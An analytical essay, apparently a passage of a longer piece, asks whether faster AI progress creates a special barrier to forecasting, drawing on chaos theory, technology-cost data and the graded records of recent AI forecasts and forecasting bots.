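Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, an introduction to the movement to enhance humans through technology, described a singularity that might transform the world within months, days or even hours. He pointed out that unpredictability is "logically distinct from abruptness" and needs its own argument. For example, demolition engineers can bring down a tower in ten seconds and know beforehand where the rubble will land. Slow changes can also be hard to predict. English changes little from one year to the next, but no linguist can say how people will pronounce it in 2500.

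The argument from speed therefore needs a link between the pace of progress and the growth of forecast errors. The following model illustrates one possible link, using invented numbers.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two years, and the forecast is useful until the error is 32 times its starting size. That takes five doublings, so the forecasting horizon is ten years. Now suppose progress becomes ten times faster after year 3, and errors also grow ten times faster. The first three years account for one and a half doublings. The remaining three and a half doublings take 0.2 years each, or 0.7 years in all, so the horizon is 3.7 years.

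The forecasters' horizon has shrunk by more than six years. But the last 0.7 years of the forecast contain developments that would have taken seven years at the old pace, so the forecast still covers ten years' worth of developments. On the per-development reading of the general-limit view, the forecasters can therefore predict as far ahead as before.

Even so, these forecasters would feel as though they were approaching a wall. Ten years before the speed-up, they can see exactly as far as the speed-up itself. With each year that passes, the last date they can foresee moves forward by only about five weeks, so when the speed-up arrives, they can see just one year beyond it. Vinge's science-fiction writers, who found the unknowable getting closer to the present, described something very similar. We should therefore expect experiences like theirs before any burst of fast progress, even if the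 ordinary limit on forecasting is the only one.

### When no amount of accuracy helps

A true barrier can appear if errors double faster and faster. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. Five doublings then take 3.875 years. If *e* is the starting error and *E* is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the horizon after any whole number of doublings is

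*T* = 4 × (1 − *e*/*E*) years.

The horizon never passes four years, however small the starting error. Data a thousand times more accurate would extend it from 3.875 years to about an hour short of four. If each doubling took 90 percent as long as the one before, instead of half as long, there would still be a limit, but it would be 20 years ahead.

Doubling times would shrink like this if progress followed a hyperbolic curve and errors kept pace with it. The barrier would then be real only if progress could actually become infinite, as it does in the formula. But some steps always take time, so suppose that errors could never double in less than a month. Halving the starting error twice more would then extend the forecast past year 4, and each halving after that would add another month.

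| How the error grows | Horizon | Horizon with a starting error 1,024 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| It doubles every two years | 10 years | 30 years |
| The same, but ten times faster after year 3 | 3.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 3.875 years | just under 4 years |
| The same, but no doubling takes less than a month | 3.875 years | 4.7 years |

The extra months would require a much more accurate starting estimate, though. While errors double every two years, reducing the starting error by about 30 percent extends a forecast by one year. Once they double every month, extending it by a year requires a starting error 4,096 times smaller. A minimum doubling time therefore removes the barrier in principle but makes little practical difference to most forecasters.

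### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

There may be a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast the atmosphere, however accurately they measure its starting state. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, became famous for chaotic equations he published in 1963. With those equations, anyone can forecast as far ahead as they like by making the starting error small enough. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that Lorenz reached a much more surprising result in 1969. He proposed that some fluids have a finite range of prediction that nobody can extend by reducing the starting error, even though the equations of motion are deterministic. According to *The real butterfly effect*, an earlier paper by Palmer and two colleagues, Lorenz meant this limit, not ordinary chaos, when he spoke of the butterfly effect.

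The limit arises because air moves on many scales, and small motions change faster than large ones. Errors in the position of a storm system double in about three days. Errors in individual clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside a cloud sooner still. Errors at each scale then spread to larger scales. A forecaster who removes the errors at one scale is left with those at the next scale down, which grow faster.

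Palmer illustrates this with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. If errors at smaller scales grow twice as fast each time the size of the boxes is halved, the first halving adds only three and a half days to the forecast, and the next adds half of that. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds 14 days, however powerful the computer. In Lorenz's calculations, cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, storm systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

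Researchers still disagree about how well this describes real weather. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the theory is widely accepted but Lorenz's model is less so, mainly because it uses an equation for two-dimensional flow. Palmer notes that nobody knows whether the full equations of fluid motion have the property. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, three critics argue that molecular friction damps out a disturbance as small as a butterfly's before it can cause a tornado. If they are right, friction stops the halving at some small scale, as the one-month minimum does in the invented model. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that in simulations of two winter storms, the largest errors were in the large-scale patterns from the start, and they concluded that large-scale errors may often be what limits such forecasts.

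If Lorenz was right, some limits on prediction are intrinsic, which is one thing that supporters of the distinct-barrier view need to establish. But his limit differs from the barrier that accelerating progress would create. When progress accelerates, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the barrier stays at one calendar date and forecasters get closer to it every year. In the atmosphere, errors double fastest while they are tiny and more slowly as they grow, so the limit is always about two weeks ahead, today as in 1969.

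Palmer thinks that work on the limits of weather prediction is also relevant to social science. Like the weather, societies have small, fast parts and large, slow ones. A conversation can change someone's vote in minutes, and a constitution can last for centuries. If small errors spread quickly enough from the small parts to the large ones, there has always been a horizon beyond which human history can't be predicted, however much data we have. Nobody has shown that such a horizon exists, but it would be an example of the ordinary limit on forecasting. Faster progress would bring it closer without making it a different kind of limit.

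Palmer also describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig divided the starting errors in weather forecasts by a thousand. In conventional, physics-based models the small errors then grew rapidly, as Lorenz's theory implies, but in an AI model they hardly grew at all. The AI had learned from records in which the smallest errors are already about as large as they can get, so it could not learn how they grow. An AI that learned forecasting from records of a period of slow change might similarly underestimate its own errors when change is much faster.

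### How errors grow in technology forecasts

Errors in forecasts of technology costs grow much more slowly than errors in chaotic systems, which double at regular intervals. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the cost histories of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past date, they extended the trend of the previous few years and compared the result with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

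They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which follows a steady trend but receives a random shock every year. The average squared error then grows roughly in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*,

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes from which the forecaster estimates the trend. The first part comes from the shocks, which accumulate but partly cancel out. The second part comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that grows with every year. When *m* is 5, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead. If errors doubled every two years, it would be more than 700 times as large.

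The actual errors grew at about the rate the formula predicts. Trends did sometimes break, but Farmer and Lafond found such breaks too small and too rare to make forecasting pointless. In their main example, they gave probabilities for a range of solar panel prices up to 2030. This is good evidence against Popper's more sweeping claims, since the forecasts needed no knowledge of the inventions that would bring the costs down. But the data come from a period when people did the inventing, so we can't tell from them whether the trends would hold through an intelligence explosion.

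The same data can show whether faster progress is harder to predict. If one technology behaved exactly like another sped up tenfold, its cost would fall ten times faster, but its yearly shocks would be only about 3.2 times as large, because the ten small shocks in each year would partly cancel. In general, a pure speed-up would make the shocks grow as the square root of the rate of improvement, an exponent of 0.5. Farmer and Lafond found an exponent of 0.72, with a standard error of 0.06, so a technology that improves ten times faster has shocks about 5.2 times as large. By the time both technologies have improved by the same amount, the accumulated error is about 1.7 times as large for the faster one.

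In the most extreme case, DNA sequencing, the cost fell by more than half in an average year, but a typical year's shock, or departure from the trend, could also change it by more than a factor of two. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2 percent a year, with typical shocks also of about 2 percent. Technologies that improve faster therefore seem to be noisier than the general-limit view would predict if they differed only in speed.

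This is weak evidence about a singularity. Farmer and Lafond compared different technologies, not the same technology before and after a speed-up. They suggest that investors may accept more risk in return for faster improvement. If so, speeding up milk production would not make its cost less predictable. They also dropped 13 technologies that were not clearly improving, including American corn, which became about 2 percent cheaper each year with shocks of about 17 percent. Dropping slow, noisy technologies while keeping slow, steady ones exaggerates the link between speed and noise.

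Faster growth also magnifies disagreements about the trend. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two estimates for the growth of AI research effort over ten years: at least a hundred-billion-fold, or at least a hundred-quadrillion-fold if AI starts to speed up its own software research. The doubling times behind these estimates differ only by a factor of about one and a half, but the totals differ by a factor of a million. If two forecasters disagreed to the same degree about human research effort, which grows by 4 percent a year, their totals after ten years would differ by about a quarter. Diminishing returns would make the difference in actual technology much smaller than a millionfold, but when growth is this fast, a small error about its rate could still ruin a ten-year forecast.

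### Can more computing power buy back the lost years?

The machines that speed up progress might also make better forecasts. Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, argues that their forecasts could not improve in proportion to their power, and demonstrates this with a simple chaotic rule: square a number, subtract 1.9, and repeat once a second. Guinn treated the number as an object's position in metres, and supposed that a forecaster measures its starting position to within an angstrom, about the width of an atom. The forecast stayed accurate for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more finely extended this only to 74 seconds. Even with measurements as fine as the Planck length, the smallest distance that physics allows anyone to measure, the forecast lasted only about three times as long as the first.

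For three bodies moving under one another's gravity, the same improvement extended the horizon 5.6 times. The horizon again grows only with the logarithm of the improvement, so forecasters would need far smaller starting errors to keep up with a speed-up. In the invented model, the error doubles five times in ten years. If errors grew ten times faster from the start, the error would double fifty times in that period, and the starting error would have to be about 35 trillion times smaller to keep the ten-year horizon.

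Guinn found diminishing returns in chess too. The chess program Stockfish searched for the best next move in 100 half-finished games it had played against itself, examining more and more positions. It was about as likely to find the best move after 8 million positions as after a billion. But Guinn defined the best move as the one Stockfish chose after a still longer search, so the test could not reveal moves that Stockfish undervalues. Guinn also mentions that AlphaZero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, had decisively beaten Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, so a better method succeeded where more searching would have helped very little.

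Forecasters could gain from better methods in the same way. A new theory might show them a slower-moving quantity to forecast, or a cause they had overlooked. A machine that can act on the world doesn't always have to predict it, just as a thermostat can regulate a room's temperature without a weather forecast. Guinn's argument is convincing about chaotic systems that nobody controls, but much less so as support for the conclusion that superintelligent machines might be only marginally more capable than people, because a small lead can be decisive. Guinn calculates that a player who finds a better move than the opponent only 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games.

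### Would self-improvement really be that fast?

In 1998 Hanson described a common way of imagining an intelligence explosion. An engineer makes itself 1 percent smarter, then does it again. Each improvement is as hard as the last, but the engineer gets quicker. If the first improvement takes a month and each one makes the engineer 1 percent faster, infinitely many improvements fit into 101 months, or about eight and a half years.

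The result depends entirely on the task staying equally hard. If each improvement is 1 percent harder than the last, every one takes a month and growth is only exponential. If each is 2 percent harder, each takes longer than the last. A barrier requires error-doubling times to keep shrinking, and that depends on whether the workers improve faster than the work gets harder.

Hanson thought self-improvement would get harder too quickly for an explosion, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design. He also argued that a faster or smarter worker makes some products cheaper once, which raises output without raising its long-term growth rate.

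Thorstad has since supported this view with figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. The semiconductor industry kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same decline, because the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

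MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but they argue that software may be an exception to the slowdown. In several areas of software, estimates suggest that doubling research effort more than doubles performance. If the same is true of AI, machines that improve their own software could produce accelerating progress without new hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at roughly even. They also think there is plenty of room for improvement, since today's language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

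The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion by pointing out that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in the machines they could design. Thorstad objected that one example from the early days of computing is no evidence of the returns after many rounds of improvement. His objection also applies to the software estimates, which draw on more evidence but still describe only the returns so far. Closing a 100,000-fold gap takes about 17 doublings. If the first took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the last few would be too short to train and test a new model.

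Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power had produced at best linear growth in performance, and challenged his opponents to name a measure that had grown faster. But whether growth counts as linear or exponential can depend on the units. One of his examples was the Elo rating of chess programs. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning.

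METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provided a clearer answer in 2025. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, it found that the length of the research tasks AI models could generally complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling about every seven months. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is exponential growth in a useful ability, but Thorstad was still right that ability grows more slowly than the inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better training has the same effect as a thirtyfold increase in computing power each year. At that rate, each doubling in task length took about seven times as much effective computing power.

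In the 1998 discussion, the philosopher Max More doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow machines of human ability, and doubted even more that it would transform the world overnight. A superintelligence would still need money, physical experiments and the cooperation of people and companies. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which change accelerates impressively but the old rules still apply. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters wrote in 2025, describes a much faster course almost month by month.

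MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that the slowest fields don't limit how fast all the others can advance. Mathematics and computer science could progress quickly even while particle physics was held up by slow experiments, and researchers with much more thinking available to them could design each experiment far better. This is a good reply about average progress, but a weaker one about products that require every part of the work to be finished, such as a new drug, which still has to go through trials.

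Thorstad's arguments count heavily against a barrier, which requires doubling times that keep shrinking, but they give much less reason to think we could still predict a few years ahead. He points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He meant this as an objection, but a tenfold speedup would still fit a century of change into a decade. In the invented model, that is enough to cut the horizon from ten years to one. Even if Thorstad is right that intelligence will never explode, we may still be unable to predict what the world will look like in two years.

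## Has forecasting become harder as AI progress has sped up?

A singularity would most likely begin in AI research, so the record of AI forecasts is the closest thing to a direct test of the argument from speed. Both views imply that one-year forecasts should be less accurate when more changes in a year. On the general-limit view, a year with three times the usual progress should be about as hard to forecast as three ordinary years. Evidence for a special barrier would have to come from forecasts that fail by more than the extra change can explain.

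A clean test would have the same people make forecasts over the same time span, on similar questions, before and after a speed-up. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, comes fairly close to this. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which are graded in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. With only about nine forecasts a year, luck would typically move a year's result by about 17 percentage points if the true success rate is one half, so even a large decline would be hard to see. The questions also change every year, and may well get harder as the field advances.

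### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He wanted it to be as realistic and detailed as possible. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades his 35 predictions for the first three years. The last column gives half credit for partly correct predictions.

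| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |

Accuracy fell as the story reached further ahead, as we would expect on either view. The table can't show whether faster progress made the later years harder to forecast, because 2024 was also the furthest away. The sample is also small, so two more mistakes about 2022 would have cut that year's score to 61 percent.

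Nardo (2026) found in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up, while most of his political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. He also put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which Nardo counts as correct.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions "frighteningly accurate", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares them to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Some of this praise reflects selection, because many people guessed about AI in 2021 and we hear most about the one who guessed well. His next scenario, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone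 knew how it would turn out.

That scenario was *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, they averaged within each category first; a plain average gives 75 percent. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75 percent.

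The errors went both ways. They had expected the best model to score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now put the lead at two months or less.

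The effect of an error about pace grows over time. Nine months after publication, reality was only about three months behind the story. But at 65 percent of the predicted speed, the events it sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75 percent, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Farmer and Lafond found the same kind of mistake in technology costs, where misjudging a trend leads to larger errors every year.

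The scenario includes a warning that its forecasts are much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. One reason given is that the later period is further away, which is the ordinary limit on forecasting. The other is the argument from speed, since the effects of AI were expected to start compounding in 2027 as AI sped up AI research. The warning does not specify how much each reason contributes. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who follow these measures unusually closely, added that even at the end of the year it would probably be hard to be very confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. They therefore expected to be unsure about the most important event in their forecast even if it was at most a year away.

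### What larger groups expected

Individual forecasters can be lucky, so it helps to look at groups. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would reach each of 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that, at the broadest level, their forecasts were "just right".

A later group did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Three of them were about language models' scores on tests called MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Superforecasters had put the chances of models reaching the scores they did at 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. They gave AI systems a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International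 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The AI experts came closer, with an average of 24.6 percent across the four outcomes against the superforecasters' 9.7, but they also underestimated the pace of progress.

The superforecasters' four misses are weaker evidence against them than the count suggests, because all four outcomes depended on how fast AI advanced in general, and one mistake about that could produce every miss. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the outcomes were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance would be that of the least likely one, 2.3 percent, or about 1 in 43. The actual chance implied by their forecasts lies somewhere between these figures.

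The same people made larger errors about a technology that was advancing slowly. Machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times. Rapid progress isn't the only cause of errors in technology forecasts. Across all 38 questions, individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend.

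Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Around the end of 2024, a project called the AI Digest collected one-year forecasts from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the results. The last column of the table shows the change the median forecaster expected as a percentage of the actual change, so 100 percent would be a perfect forecast.

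| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Expected change as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
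| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

These forecasters foresaw most of what happened in an unusually eventful year. Relative to the amount of change, their benchmark errors are not obviously worse than the error of the 1972 forecaster who overestimated the rise in carbon dioxide by about a quarter. This roughly fits the general-limit view, according to which the year was harder to forecast than a quiet one because more happened in it.

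The most striking failure was that forecasters underestimated revenue. Part of the error came from a starting figure that was several months out of date, but many forecasters also based their forecasts on twofold or threefold growth, and Epoch AI estimates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year. Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2 percent, and the result was about 0.6 percent.

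By 2026, most forecasters were underestimating the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of several groups, and his own, with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd thinks they were only slightly so, but by his own rule for correcting their forecasts, what they promised in six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long.

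Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, made forecasts for both 2025 and 2026, so her record is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. For 2025 she was "somewhat too bullish" about benchmark scores and far too low on revenue, according to Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year, and five that she gave about a 20 percent chance. Seven months later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected.

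Her probabilities imply about five successes by December, or about three by mid-August at a steady rate. By her count, AI had clearly managed two of the tasks: playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at that summer's Olympiad. It had arguably managed two more, making a simple computer game and writing a publishable math paper. No AI was yet known to have organized a wedding for a hundred guests, another of the tasks. Her forecasts had become too cautious, but they were still useful.

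### Extending the curve of task lengths

METR measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete with 50 percent or 80 percent success. The measure is popular with forecasters because it rose steadily for years, but it also shows how quickly a sensible forecast can go out of date.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel how long a task AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly nine-tenths of the growth that the median expert expected over eight months, measured in doublings,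 had therefore occurred within 18 days of the survey's opening.

The experts' answer was reasonable, since it in effect extended the old trend. If the record doubled every seven months, the rate METR reported in 2025, it would rise from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.4 by the end of December. One jump doesn't prove that the trend had become steeper, because the record moves only when METR tests a better model, and a single release can bring several months of growth at once. But Cotra had a similar experience with METR's measure at 50 percent success. In January she forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, and by early March she thought that was clearly too low.

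The panel expected the trend to slow sharply over the longer term. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight-hour tasks by 2030. Eight hours is about one and a quarter doublings beyond 3.4 hours, so each doubling would take more than two years.

Lifland and Kokotajlo instead expected the doublings to speed up. In one of their models from April 2025, set to the speed of *AI 2027*, each doubling takes less time than the last, and METR's results up to early 2026 stayed almost exactly on its central path. By the end of 2026 that path reaches tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. To get there from the May result, the record task length would have to double more than five times in under eight months. A seven-month doubling time gives less than seven hours for the same date. Until recently both curves fitted the data tolerably well, because exponential and hyperbolic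 growth look alike at first. Forecasters who agreed closely about 2025 could therefore disagree by a factor of about eighteen about the end of 2026.

Even a correct forecast of METR's measure might not tell us how useful AI is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 percent success, the task lengths estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The figures from *AI 2027* were more than a hundred times as long as those observed at either company. Real work is messier than a test, with unclear goals and slow feedback. Naam's comparison is therefore only weak evidence that people misjudged the METR curve. It is much better evidence that the curve measures something narrower than the work they cared about. Revenue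 is evidence in the other direction, since customers paid for AI much sooner than most forecasters expected.

### Trends and events

The forecasters of 2025 predicted several benchmark scores well but did much worse at predicting whether specific events would happen. For example, they gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", and it did. They gave a 40 percent chance of a similar rise for persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its list of risks, so nobody could score that question.

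Many events in AI happen only when a rising ability crosses some threshold, so forecasts of these events are sensitive to errors about how fast the ability grows. Suppose a task needs eight times today's ability, and forecasters expect ability to double every year. They will expect AI to manage the task in three years. If ability actually doubles every eight months, AI will manage it in two. At that point the forecast of ability is too low by a factor of two, which is about the size of the error on revenue in 2025, but a forecast that AI would not do the task within two years is completely wrong.

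The most dramatic cases are in mathematics. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of the year, less than six months away. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one since 2000. In November AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists the announcement, by an Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Claude.

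One such surprise doesn't show that the forecasters reasoned badly, since events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. But it fits a pattern in mathematics. In January, Cotra gave AI about a 20 percent chance of writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of the year. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. She hesitated to count the task as done only because people doubted that the agents could write up the results well enough.

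There were also warnings. Several AI systems had earned gold-level scores at the 2025 Olympiad while failing its hardest problem, and in July 2026 more than one achieved a perfect score. Cotra had given AI an 80 percent chance of solving the hardest problem. Superforecasters in 2022 had thought a gold medal very unlikely, but four years later a well-informed forecaster could see that a perfect score was close. Forecasts of these events improved as the events approached, although for the Riemann hypothesis most of the improvement came too late to be useful.

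Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published the exam in early 2025, they reported a best score of 8 percent and thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of the year. One X user predicted 75 percent by then. *2025 in AI predictions* marks that prediction false, because the highest score it found was 37.2 percent, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools. That nearly matched the X user's prediction eleven months late, which is an ordinary delay by Todd's rule for company leaders.

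Another well-known forecast was also too fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI revenue would be running at $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* calls this his clearest miss, because the best figure was $60 billion. One reader pointed out that this verdict came before April, with three months still to go.

Forecasts missed in both directions, so forecasters can't correct for the misses by expecting everything sooner. They have to know which quantities are likely to change faster than expected and which more slowly, and past results give only rough guidance. Benchmarks were the most predictable over a year. Revenue grew faster and mathematical discoveries came sooner than expected, while public opinion changed more slowly.

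Nardo argues that AI will become harder to forecast for a reason unrelated to the speed of the technology. Forecasters earned their reputations by extending graphs of technical progress, but the course of AI will increasingly depend on politics, international relations, the economy and culture, where their record is worse. This seems plausible, and it would make forecasts less accurate overall even if technical trends remained just as predictable. If accuracy does decline, it would be worth checking whether the questions had changed before attributing the decline to acceleration.

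### What a good one-year record leaves open

There is surprisingly little evidence for trusting people about what comes next in AI because they have forecast it well so far. In the 2025 survey, half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected such machines later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

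This makes sense if the groups agree about the present trend and disagree about what it leads to. Someone who expects AI research to speed itself up in 2028 and someone who expects it to stall can make the same forecast for 2026, because the events they disagree about would come later. Serious opinion therefore varies widely. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026 expected most panellists to agree by 2050 that general AI exists, if they ever agree on this before 2100, and thought there was a one-in-four chance it would take until after 2065. The 2025 survey used a different definition and drew on people who already followed AI closely, but twenty years is a large gap between two informed groups.

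The choice of questions also biases the record. People prefer to forecast things that are easy to score, and Cotra notes that tasks which are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Many forecasts of progress on these tasks will therefore look too slow, even if AI's effects on the wider world arrive when forecasters expected.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that no superintelligence has yet appeared. People still direct AI research, raise the money and decide which models to release, so the forecasts tested so far all concern a world shaped mostly by human aims and institutions. They are useful evidence about fast progress, but weak evidence about whether we could forecast the decisions of superior minds.

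### Machines as forecasters

Forecasters can improve even when their subject is becoming harder to predict. In 2024, the best AI systems were clearly worse than skilled people at predicting current events. Two ongoing comparisons show how much this has changed.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates the other half from data such as share prices and conflict statistics. In October 2025 the best model had an average squared error of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. A straight-line extension of the trend had models matching superforecasters in late 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*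 reports that by July 2026 several AI systems had errors statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. So a forecast of AI progress came true slightly early, although the leading systems in July used search tools and combined several models, while the projection was based on simpler systems that did neither.

There are good reasons to treat this as only a rough tie. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of later questions. *The copier line* (2026) points out that their score rests on 521 questions from data and only 57 from markets, though each set counts for half. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some systems may do little more than copy market prices. When GPT-4.5 was given those prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment has an interest here because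 it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the first problem by having people and bots answer the same new questions at about the same time. Its score compares how much probability each team gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots scored −20 against a team of ten professional forecasters, which means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 the bots scored −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the latest round, or about a quarter of one percent less probability. Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. The four best individual forecasters are still human professionals.

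*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) projected in May that simple bots would overtake the professionals around June 2027. It estimated that good supporting software was worth about nine months of progress in the models, which would move the date for bots with that software to around September 2026, close to when the better-equipped bots drew level. It also cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an AI assistant made human forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate.

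de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he had changed his mind. AI agents then held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. He works with a company that makes such agents.

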